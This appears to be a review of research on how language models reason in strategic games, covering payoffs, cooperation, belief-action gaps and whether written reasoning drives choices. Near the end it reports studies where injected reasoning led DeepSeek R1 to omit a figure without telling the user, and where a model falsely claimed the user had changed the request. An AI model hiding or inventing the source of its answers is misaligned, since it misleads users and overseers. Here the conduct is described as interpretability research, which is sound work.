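Suppose the opponent plays rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s. Rock then earns an average of s − 3p, paper earns 3r − s, and scissors earns p − r. In equilibrium all three must earn the same, and because the game is symmetric and zero-sum, that amount is 0. So s = 3p, s = 3r and p = r. The probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

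$$r=\tfrac15,\qquad p=\tfrac15,\qquad s=\tfrac35$$

Players should most often choose scissors, the only move that never wins or loses 3 points. Paper is tempting because it can win 3, and scissors beats paper. The study describes the right adjustment as favoring the moves with higher rewards, but a model that switched to paper for that reason would be responding to the new payoff without accounting for how it affects the opponent's choices.

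An opponent could easily beat a player who kept to the familiar strategy of playing each move one-third of the time. Always playing paper would earn the opponent an average of (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point per round, or 16 points over 24 rounds.

Georgousis and colleagues report that many models stayed close to one-third each. This would be a good example of recall, since the even mix is the textbook answer to the ordinary game. They link it to total scores near zero, but those scores don't support the claim, because two copies of a model in a zero-sum game average about zero however badly they play, and an opponent who uses the equilibrium mix holds every strategy to zero on average. A model can also identify the right mix and fail to produce it, as Foster found with newer models in a version of matching pennies. The majority vote makes mixing even harder, because it favors the move a model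 already chooses most often.

### When scissors beats rock

Georgousis and colleagues also reversed the rules, so that scissors beats rock, rock beats paper and paper beats scissors. Mathematically this is only a change of names, since each move still beats one other and loses to one other. But a model that relied on the usual rules would now get the winner wrong.

The most informative opponent was again a program that repeats a fixed cycle of moves. A model that predicts the next move can win every round, for a total of 24 points in the ordinary and reversed games and 40 with the tripled stake. The average scores were:

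| | Ordinary rules | Tripled stake | Reversed rules | Reversed rules, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0 | −4.0 | −4.4 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | 35.0 | −12.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 28.0 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | 34.4 | −2.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | 30.6 | −7.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | 13.8 | −7.4 | −4.0 |
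| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | 15.2 | −7.4 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | 34.8 | −12.4 | −6.2 |

Tripling the stake caused most models little trouble. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, for example, earned 80 percent of the maximum under one set of payoffs and 77 percent under the other. This is not evidence that the models recalculated anything, because a player who expects rock should play paper whether it wins 1 point or 3.

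With the plain prompt, reversing the rules lowered all eight models' scores, seven of them to below zero. Against this opponent, new names therefore lowered scores more than new payoffs did, which is the opposite of the paper's general conclusion.

A score well below zero is more revealing than a score of zero, because random play would average about zero. Any move that loses under the reversed rules would have won under the ordinary ones. With step-by-step prompts and voting, Claude 3.5 averaged −20.5 over two games, where losing every round would have given −24. The simplest explanation is that it predicted the program's next move correctly and then applied the old rule. But if the program cycles from rock to paper to scissors, a model would also lose every time by applying the new rule to the program's last move instead of its next one. The moves in each round would show which mistake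 the models made.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average scores of four Claude versions well above zero, so those models could apply the reversed rule when prompted to work through it. With the plain prompt, they seem to have used the familiar rule instead. The averages are uncertain because scores varied widely between games. For Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, the standard deviation was 14.5 points with the plain prompt.

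People would probably make mistakes at first too if told that scissors now beats rock, and a few early losses would not mean that they couldn't reason. But most people would presumably correct themselves after losing several rounds. Some models were still losing at the end of 24 rounds, even though they saw the moves and payoffs of all earlier rounds before each choice.

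## How reasoning before the choice changes play

Asking several Claude models to reason step by step helped them follow the reversed rules of rock-paper-scissors, so what a model writes before it chooses can change its play. To measure this effect, researchers keep the game fixed and vary the reasoning. The cleanest way is to give one model different prompts, because its weights stay the same. Many researchers instead compare a standard model with a reasoning model from the same company. The two models were trained differently, so they might play differently even if neither wrote anything before choosing. The standard model may also be a poor baseline because, as Kader and Lee point out, developers have probably begun to train standard models on material from reasoning models.

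### Examples that show every step

*Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) gave Codex, a long-outdated OpenAI model, two solved games with every step written out, then tested it on new ones. The main test used 35 two-player games, with five versions each of seven types, such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. The prompt described the opponent as naive, meaning someone who assumes the other player picks at random.

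The examples taught a fixed procedure. In snowdrift, with the payoffs from the previous section, the model would first predict the opponent's move. Cooperating earns the opponent 5 or 3, an average of 4, and defecting earns 10 or 2, an average of 6, so a naive opponent defects. The model would then compare its own payoffs against a defector, 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and cooperate. In level-k terms, the opponent is at level 1 and the model's correct choice is at level 2.

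These are the percentages of games in which Codex chose the best response:

| Prompt | Players move together | Players move in turn | Two-stage games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 29 | 60 | 30 |
| Rules and "think step by step" | 49 | 54 | 37 |
| Two examples with answers only | 37 | 71 | 27 |
| Two examples with every step | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| The same, without the search through actions | 66 | 74 | 50 |
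| The same, without the working for the payoffs | 89 | 69 | 47 |

In simultaneous-move games, random guessing would find the best response about half the time, and the general instruction to think step by step only brought Codex up to that level. Detailed examples raised its performance above chance.

Codex could also apply the procedure to goals that the examples never mentioned. When Gandhi and colleagues told both players to maximize how far their own payoff exceeded the other's, Codex was right in 33 of 35 games. Under this goal, both players in the stag hunt should hunt the hare, because hunting the stag alone puts a player behind, while hunting the hare never does. A model that repeated the cooperative answer would get this wrong. In larger games, with up to six actions or five players, the written search grew too long and accuracy fell. Accuracy recovered fully when the researchers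 let the model split the search into separate queries and use a calculator.

Gandhi and colleagues scored best responses to a naive opponent and did not focus on equilibria, although Nie and colleagues cite their work as a case of models choosing the equilibrium in famous games whose answers they could have memorized. Memorization also cannot easily explain the results with new goals. The experiment's main limit is that the researchers supplied the method, so it shows that a model can carry out a strategic calculation in writing, but not that it would do so on its own. The experiment may also explain why solved examples worsened the performance of the model that Nie and colleagues tested, since that model had to answer without written working.

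### Estimating depth when players make mistakes

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 language models, all from early 2025 or before, in 13 games. They estimated each language model's depth of reasoning with the truncated quantal response model, which combines the cognitive hierarchy model with the assumption that players make mistakes, but make fewer when a mistake would lower their payoff more.

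As before, the number of reasoning steps that players take follows a Poisson distribution with average tau. A player who takes k steps works out $U_k(a)$, the payoff to expect from action a against players who take fewer steps, and then picks a with probability

$$p_k(a)=\frac{e^{\gamma k\,U_k(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\gamma k\,U_k(b)}}$$

Gamma measures how strongly players respond to payoffs in a particular game. A player at step 0 picks at random because every exponent is zero.

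In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with tau and gamma set to 1, a step-1 player assumes its opponent chooses at random. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, which gives an 82 percent chance of defecting. A step-2 player expects an even mixture of step-0 and step-1 opponents, who defect 66 percent of the time on average. Defecting then yields about 1.34 more than cooperating, and because a step-2 player is also twice as sensitive to payoffs, its chance of defecting rises to 94 percent. The predicted share of defectors is the average over all steps, weighted by how common each step is. A program then finds the tau and gamma that make a language model's 30 answers most probable.

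This method does not reliably separate depth of reasoning (tau) from sensitivity to payoffs (gamma). In a symmetric game with two actions, the 30 answers reduce to a single percentage, and many pairs of tau and gamma fit it equally well. A model that defects 80 percent of the time could have a tau of about 1 and respond strongly to payoffs, or a tau of 3 and respond weakly. If a model gives the predicted answer every time, a higher tau always fits better, so the estimate depends on where the program stops searching. That is probably why a value of about 4.225 appears 14 times in the results, across seven models. A model that always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma would get a tau near 0, even if it had thought carefully about the benefits to both players.

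The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 had the highest estimates of tau in most of the games, but not all. In the basic mixed-motive game, o1's tau was 0.14, while GPT-4o's was 1.67.

Jia and colleagues also retested 13 of the models with an added request to reason step by step. Across games where both estimates exist, tau rose 81 times and fell 85 times. Claude 3 Opus's tau rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game and fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game. DeepSeek V2.5 benefited most, with a higher tau in 10 of the 13 games.

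Jia and colleagues conclude that asking models to reason before choosing helps those whose reasoning is shallow and can distract those that already reason well. Noise could produce the same pattern, because unusually low estimates tend to rise when researchers repeat a test and unusually high ones tend to fall, even if the prompt has no effect. A second run with the original prompt would have shown how much of the change was noise. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), Jia and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning and found distinct styles, such as guarding against the worst case or predicting the opponent, but no consistent advantage for longer reasoning.

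### Step-by-step prompts in the beauty contest

Vignesh Natarajkumar, Takayuki Ito and Rafik Hadfi compared two prompts in a repeated beauty contest (workshop paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In each of five rounds, four copies of the same Qwen 2.5 model (2024) chose numbers from 0 to 200, and the target was half the average. They tested four model sizes and repeated each experiment ten times.

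With either prompt, the models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters chose numbers in a narrow range and did not approach 0. The models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters started with lower numbers and moved down over the rounds, faster with the step-by-step prompt.

Besides asking for longer reasoning, that prompt had the model answer three questions: what the last target was, how the other players would adjust to it, and which number would come closest to half the average. The standard prompt only told the model to reflect on the rules and the history. The faster descent may come from the extra reasoning or from the hint to start from the last target. When players just name the last target, their guesses fall towards 0 without any prediction, as in the ten-round contests with feedback. Adding the three questions to the standard prompt, but allowing only a number in reply, would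 help to separate the effect of the hint from that of the reasoning.

### Less cooperation in public goods games

In games of pure calculation, better reasoning should bring a model closer to the right answer. Public goods games are different because what is best for each player is bad for the group. Suppose each of N players starts with e tokens, player i contributes $c_i$ of them, and the experimenter multiplies all contributions by α and divides them equally. Player i ends up with

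$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_j c_j$$

Each token a player contributes returns α/N to that player. If α is between 1 and N, every contribution raises the group's total payoff, but keeping every token is the dominant strategy in a single round. Reasoning about payoffs should therefore reduce cooperation, even if the player doesn't predict what the others will do.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this prediction with groups of four and a multiplier of 2. Each player either kept 100 points or contributed all of them, and each contribution returned 50 points to the contributor. GPT-4o, asked directly, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Its contribution rate fell sharply when it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, and was 33 percent with 15 steps. In another test, the researchers showed GPT-4o its first answer and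 asked it to consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced contributions by 58 percent.

The weights were the same, so the change in prompt must have caused the drop. But the prompt did not tell the model what to aim for. In one five-step reply, GPT-4o compared the consequences of both choices and then, as its last step, added a selfish goal of its own, to "ensure self-interest." A player who wanted the group to earn as much as possible could make the same comparison and contribute, because each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total.

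Li and Shirado also compared standard models with reasoning models from the same companies. These are the numbers of cooperative choices in 100 trials:

| Standard model → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

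Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. Only the Claude pair compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off, and the drop there was small. DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, already hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, though the prompt left it free to write a short analysis first. The large drops for OpenAI and Google may be due as much to training as to reasoning.

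In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round they first chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without that option. Average contributions were:

| Model | Tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
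| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The standard models all contributed more than the reasoning models, and Llama contributed about as much as people had in an earlier experiment (18.3). Every model had to write a justification before giving its number, so the study does not compare reasoning with no reasoning, despite its title. The best comparison within one model shows the opposite pattern, with o3-mini contributing more as its reasoning effort increased. However, the high-effort result comes from a single run, and the model's choice of group also changed. It joined the group with punishments 43 percent of the time at low effort and every time at medium effort. In that group, a selfish player who expects others to punish free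 riders can gain by contributing.

Reasoning does not consistently reduce cooperation in newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than whether it was a reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it.

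Cooperation can also collapse without any written reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma with direct prompting while the researchers varied how many past rounds the prompt included. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time with one past round in the prompt and 25 percent with 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time, regardless of the number of past rounds.

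### Calculation or a second habit

GPT-4o's near-automatic cooperation under direct prompting looks like a habit, and Li and Shirado suspect that training on human feedback produced it. If the model stops cooperating when it reasons first, the change could come from another learned habit rather than from calculation. The standard textbook analysis of a public goods game compares the two payoffs, notes that contributing is dominated, and concludes that a player should free-ride. A model that has learned to write this analysis whenever it has room to write would also stop contributing.

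Some evidence supports this second explanation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), models had to share information. Sharing did not lower their own payoffs, so they had no reason to bargain, yet o3 repeatedly wrote about leverage and bargaining positions, and GPT-5-mini proposed trades although the task had no market. Li and Shirado also found that o1 contributed somewhat more often when they raised the starting endowment. A player who only compared payoffs would not have changed, because contributing is a losing choice at any endowment.

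The setup used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could even have strengthened such a habit, because each model's input included the justifications it had written in the last five rounds. After o1-mini argued for free-riding, that argument was part of the input for its next decision.

Written reasoning about payoffs does not always lead to free-riding. Llama 3.3 justified contributing all 20 tokens partly by claiming that higher project earnings would raise its own payoff. This was a mistake, because in a group of seven each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor. Llama also argued that contributing might influence how others rewarded it, which is a better reason. By contrast, o1-mini's replies gave the correct textbook analysis of the payoffs.

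The best evidence for calculation comes from changing the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice for each player. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all reasoning models, cooperated every time, while older non-reasoning models did not. If the reasoning models had a habit of writing arguments for defection, they would have defected here too. They also did not cooperate indiscriminately, and in the main experiment they mostly stopped when the other player was extortionate. The harmony test had only one run per model in each condition, and a model could pass it by recognizing the game, but these models evidently distinguished a game that rewards cooperation from one that does not.

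Two controls would better distinguish the explanations. Researchers could have a model write 15 steps about an irrelevant topic, such as the history of the word "project," before it decides whether to contribute. If contributions fell as far as they did after 15 steps about the game, the content of the reasoning would not be responsible for the drop. Researchers could also start the reasoning from a false premise, such as that the project multiplies contributions by five instead of two. With four players, a contribution of 100 would then return 125 to the contributor, so a model that calculates from its written premise should contribute, while one with a free-riding habit should still refuse. However, a model that contributed might only be following the text it had written.

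Neither public goods study included these controls. Li and Shirado varied the number of steps but did not control what GPT-4o wrote in them. Gandhi and colleagues came closer in 2023 by removing parts of the reasoning from their examples. When they removed the search through actions, accuracy in simultaneous games fell from 100 to 66 percent. This suggests that the content mattered, but the removal also made the examples shorter.

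## Whether stated beliefs about opponents match the choice

Researchers can check whether a model acts on its beliefs without knowing whether those beliefs are right. They take the model's stated belief about its opponent, work out the best response to that belief, and compare it with the model's action. The difference in expected payoff is called regret. In the stag hunt from the first section, a hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability 0.7 expects 1.4 from the stag and 1 from a rabbit, so choosing the rabbit has a regret of 0.4.

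In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 games with three actions per player and said what they expected their opponents to do. On average, they did not best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, and their beliefs showed deeper thinking than their actions did. A model that sometimes acts against its stated belief may therefore be no less strategic than a person.

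### Following a belief the researchers supply

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested eight models on the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a new matrix game without a story. The models were OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 3.2. In the first experiment, the researchers told each model how deeply its opponent reasoned and checked whether the model chose the best response. A choice counted as a best response if its regret was exactly zero in the 11–20 game and the matrix game, or if it was within 5 percent of the right number in the beauty contest.

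In their beauty contest, eleven players chose numbers from 1,250 to 8,761, and the target was nine-tenths of the average. Starting from the midpoint, the guesses for levels 1 to 4 are about 4,505, 4,054, 3,649 and 3,284. Models are unlikely to have seen this sequence in their training data.

The reasoning models did clearly better than the others, and most models could find the best response at fairly deep levels. Models that wrote more were not more accurate. Scores were lowest in the beauty contest. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute this to arithmetic errors, partly because scores rose when they accepted errors of up to 10 percent. But each level's number is 10 percent below the one before, so the looser limit also accepts the answer of a model that took one step too many. The higher scores could therefore be due to either bad arithmetic or miscounted steps.

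### The unlabeled matrix game

The matrix game was meant to rule out memory. One player chooses a row from A to F and the other a column from K to P. In the published table, both players receive the same payoff in every cell, so one number per cell is enough:

| | K | L | M | N | O | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 27 | **96** | 39 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 77 | 56 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 30 |
| C | 72 | 63 | 41 | 81 | 48 | 77 |
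| D | 73 | 37 | 26 | 82 | 24 | 92 |
| E | 45 | 26 | 91 | 19 | 85 | 32 |
| F | 58 | 48 | 83 | 67 | 25 | **94** |

A cell is a pure-strategy equilibrium if its number is the highest in both its row and its column. Only A with M (96) and F with P (94) qualify.

The game works well as a test of whether a model can follow a given belief. Row C has the highest average payoff against a column player who picks at random, so C is the level-1 choice. A level-1 column player picks K, and the best response to K is B. Repeating this reasoning gives C, B, D, E, F and A as the row player's choices at levels 1 to 6, and the choices then alternate between F and A. Each of the first six levels has a different answer, so a model that always chose the row with the largest number would be right at only one of them, level 6. The matrix was also new, so a model could not have recalled the answers.

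This game is a much weaker test of whether a model can understand an opponent, because the players want exactly the same thing. A model that confused its opponent's payoffs with its own would make no mistakes. A model left to choose freely could also find the largest number in the table, 96, and play A. If its opponent did the same, they would reach the better equilibrium without either having thought about the other. When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli had the models play against an expert, the choices leaned toward the highest payoff. The prompt also told the models to work through each step of the recursive reasoning, so the researchers supplied the method, as in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Giving the column player different payoffs would make the game much more demanding.

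### Beliefs the models form themselves

In the next experiment, the models played the nine-tenths contest against people, with the depth of reasoning left open. The three leading reasoning models, o3, Claude 3.7 with thinking and DeepSeek R1, most often stopped at level 3. Claude 3.7 without thinking, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 most often stopped at level 4, Mistral at level 1 and o3-mini at level 9.

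Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli conclude that the models deliberately limited their depth of reasoning because they expected people to reason only a few steps. Some of the written reasoning supports this. Claude 3.7 with thinking sometimes worked down to 3,285 and then went back up to 3,650, reasoning that most people stop earlier. In 37 percent of its replies and 21 percent of o3's, the reasoning continued past the number the model chose. But Claude's explanations of 3,650 were inconsistent. In one reply it called the number level 3 and expected most players to use levels 1 to 3, while in another it called the same number level 2 and expected most people to use one or two levels. The researchers also had no separate measure of belief. They inferred each model's depth from its choices and written reasoning, so some of the agreement between belief and choice results from the method itself.

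They got better evidence by changing the opponent. In a standard two-thirds contest, the most common levels were as follows, where "limit" means that the model went straight to the equilibrium of 0:

| | Not specified | People | Language models | Experts | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | limit | limit | limit |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | limit | limit |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | limit | limit |
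| o3-mini | limit | 2 | limit | limit | limit |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | limit |
| DeepSeek V3 | limit | 4 | limit | limit | limit |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 3 | limit | limit | limit |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | limit | 2 | limit | 5 | limit |

All eight models reasoned less deeply against people than against other language models. A level-2 guess is about 22, close to the 25 that won in Nagel's experiment, so the models that chose level 2 against people predicted them well. They could also have learned this choice as a habit from published accounts of the contest. Habit is a weaker explanation for the choices against other language models, since far fewer texts describe how language models play. For those choices, Claude reasoned that models learn from people and so probably go one level deeper.

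The results in the last column may depend less on models recognizing themselves than they seem to. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.

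In the 11–20 game, the models did not follow the cycle of best responses. Some switched to equilibrium reasoning and chose a number from 15 to 20, the range the mixed equilibrium uses. Others picked a number at the end of a range without going through the steps. Replies that mentioned Nash did not always choose a number from 15 to 20. DeepSeek R1 did so in 332 of 345 such replies (96 percent), Claude 3.7 without thinking in 28 of 177 (16 percent), and DeepSeek V3 in 103 of 466 (22 percent). A random choice would fall in that range 60 percent of the time.

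Models that found the equilibrium usually chose one number instead of mixing, as newer models did in Foster's matching pennies. In one reply, o3-mini wrote that every number from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average against an equilibrium player, and chose 15 because it was the lowest. This choice has zero regret given the model's stated belief, so it counts as coherent under the test. An opponent who noticed that the model picks the lowest of these numbers could ask for 14 and earn 34.

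### Good information and poor choices

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024 and Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B from 2025, and had them answer with only a letter or a move. They used three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games with two actions and random payoffs, the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability that the model had to infer.
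- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each held one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, a party game, all players but one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who does not know it.

Sobotka and colleagues obtained the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by reading them from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. They recorded the activations just before the model chose, over thousands of games. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict something hidden from the model, such as the opponent's probability of playing A, and tested the probe on new games.

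The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden facts. This comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of games with known answers and the models were not. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a similar formula on the facts in Llama's prompt, including the past moves and the payoffs, instead of on its activations. This formula estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the "belief" the probe found may be little more than a count of past moves. The probe did much better than the formula on the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type. The formula did no better than chance on these, even though it had the payoffs or strategies needed to work them out. A weighted sum of the facts is not enough to find either one, so the network must have done some of the calculation itself.

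The chain from observation to belief broke when the models had to combine several steps. In the simplest version, the prompt described two types of opponent, for example one who plays A 28 percent of the time and one who plays it 63 percent of the time. Seeing A should multiply the odds of the second type by

$$\frac{0.63}{0.28}=2.25$$

so a player who started with even odds should now give the second type a probability of 69 percent. In this version, probes identified the opponent's type in more than 75 percent of games for the larger models. When each type played differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65 percent. When the types differed only in their payoffs, so that the model had to derive each type's strategy first, it was sometimes close to chance.

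The beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence. Early in a matrix game, the changes in Llama's beliefs were about the right size, but later they were too small. By round 10, the correlation between the models' actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half of its initial value. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* found a similar weakness in 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B stated while playing two-player poker. The beliefs were closer to the odds based on the cards alone than to the odds based on both the cards and the opponent's bets.

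The models also did not fully act on their beliefs about their opponents. In about 95 percent of the matrix games, the best response to the belief read by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play. That figure makes the models look worse than they were, because play was measured by the probabilities given to both actions, so even a model that gave the better action a probability of 99 percent would count as having lost something. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's payoff was only 34.4 percent of the way from random play to the best possible play, which is what it would have earned by picking the better action about 67 percent of the time in every game. Best responding to the probed belief would have recovered 96.2 percent of the payoff it missed. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern with the beliefs the models stated in words.

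Some of these mismatches are errors in comparing payoffs rather than failures to use beliefs. When payoffs are random and each player has two actions, a player has a dominant action in half of all games, and that action is the best response whatever the player believes. In the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a model that chooses A has compared the payoffs wrongly.

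Part of the problem was that the model tended to choose A. When A was the best response, the model often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but when B was the best response, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. The model favored the letter A even when the researchers listed B first. Stating the belief about the opponent in the prompt made the choices more balanced but did not consistently raise payoffs.

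Sobotka and colleagues also changed the beliefs directly by adding the probe's weights to the activations. In the matrix games, this moved the model's choices toward those it would make against the new kind of opponent in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the intervention did no better than chance. The probed belief therefore affected choices in the matrix games, but not strongly.

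A model can also choose well without the belief that the researchers looked for. In a version where the prompt always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time and Qwen3 86 percent of the time when the opponent's types differed only in payoffs. The probes were worst at identifying the type in this condition. The models may have chosen directly from the payoffs and the opponent's past moves.

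### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included Qwen3 32B, so the difference between their models explains less than it seems to. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli used Qwen3 32B as a reasoning model, while Sobotka and colleagues had it answer with a single letter. Whether a model could reason in writing may therefore matter more than which model was used.

Sobotka and colleagues' tests of newer models support this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, which could reason before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost all the tests, kept updating them better and mostly lost the preference for one letter. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, still preferred one letter, B, but it nearly closed the gap between belief and action in two-action games. Best responding to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 percent of those games, compared with 28.1 percent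 of three-action games. Something besides written reasoning therefore also helps, at least in very small games.

Sobotka and colleagues take the increase as a sign that more complex games reopen the gap between stated beliefs and choices. But some increase is likely anyway, because beliefs matter much more often in the larger games. With random payoffs, one action is dominant in half of the two-action games but in only one-ninth of the three-action games. Even 28.1 percent compares well with the results for people in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's three-action games, although those people had no history to learn from.

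The studies also measured different abilities. A model told that its opponent is at level 4 has one definite action to respond to, while a model shown eight past moves has to estimate a probability and then compare two averages. The models Zhang and Sarkar tested also did much worse when they had to infer an opponent's depth than when the prompt stated it. The studies' findings are therefore compatible. Reasoning models from 2025 could usually work out the consequences of a belief they were given, while models that had to answer at once often ignored information they had. Testing one model on the same games with reasoning on and off, and asking for its beliefs both times, would show how much of the difference comes from the reasoning.

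### Whether the written reasoning causes the choice

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli rely partly on what the models wrote, and a model's explanation may have little to do with its choice. GPT-4, for instance, kept asking for 19 in the 11–20 game after the reason it gave no longer applied. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They usually test part of this faithfulness by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

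One method is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer. *LIFT* (2025) measures how much the answer depends on step i and everything after it as

$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

where q is the question, a the answer and r the steps of reasoning. If a model defects with probability 0.9 after its full reasoning and 0.45 after the first two steps, the score for step 3 is log 2, or about 0.69. A score near 0 means that the earlier steps had already settled the answer. Cutting has a drawback, as *CRoS* (2026) points out. It also removes information, so the answer may change only because the model now has to guess.

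Another method is to put a mistake into one step and have the model continue. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with more than 21,000 continuations by Google's Gemma 2 9B, an older model. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning problems. The model apparently did not need its written steps for the easy questions. A small version of DeepSeek R1, trained to reason, was less likely to carry a mistake through to its answer. If the pattern holds for games, the written steps may matter little in a two-by-two matrix and much more in a long calculation.

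Editing a model's written reasoning can also exaggerate how much the model normally depends on it, because the model may reread the edited text and follow it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared two interventions on chains of made-up facts. Rewriting a step changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one in 88.2 percent of cases. Replacing only the activations at that step, with the text unchanged, did so in 76.9 percent. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps as the problems grew longer, with the success rate for replacing activations falling from 68 percent for two steps to 30 percent for six.

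In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers gave DeepSeek R1 a neutral request for a list of historical figures and inserted into its private reasoning a first-person line in which it decided on its own to leave out Abraham Lincoln. The model continued as though the decision were its own and did not disclose it to the user. However, the reasoning models in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) often failed to use a correct solution that researchers had inserted into their reasoning.

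A model's reasoning can shape its answer and still give a false explanation of where that answer came from. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small version of DeepSeek R1 for a haiku about a quark while adding the concept of antibiotics to its activations. The model wrote that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics, which never happened, and produced a haiku about antibiotics. A model with a strong habit of defecting could likewise invent a reason to defect, such as that its opponent seems about to cheat.

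### Cutting the reasoning in a repeated game

None of those experiments used games, but Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, applied the cutting method to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 played 250 games of 30 rounds against five simple programs. The prompt gave the last ten rounds and a 70 percent chance that the game would continue. The researchers stopped the reasoning after every sentence and asked which program the opponent was and whether the model would cooperate or defect. They calculated these percentages from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers:

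| Opponent | Identified, before → after reasoning | Best action, before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 → 88 | 27 → 83 |
| Always defects | 91 → 96 | 34 → 94 |
| Random | 0 → 26 | 32 → 87 |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10 → 21 | 41 → 88 |
| Copies the model's last move | 49 → 51 | 71 → 35 |

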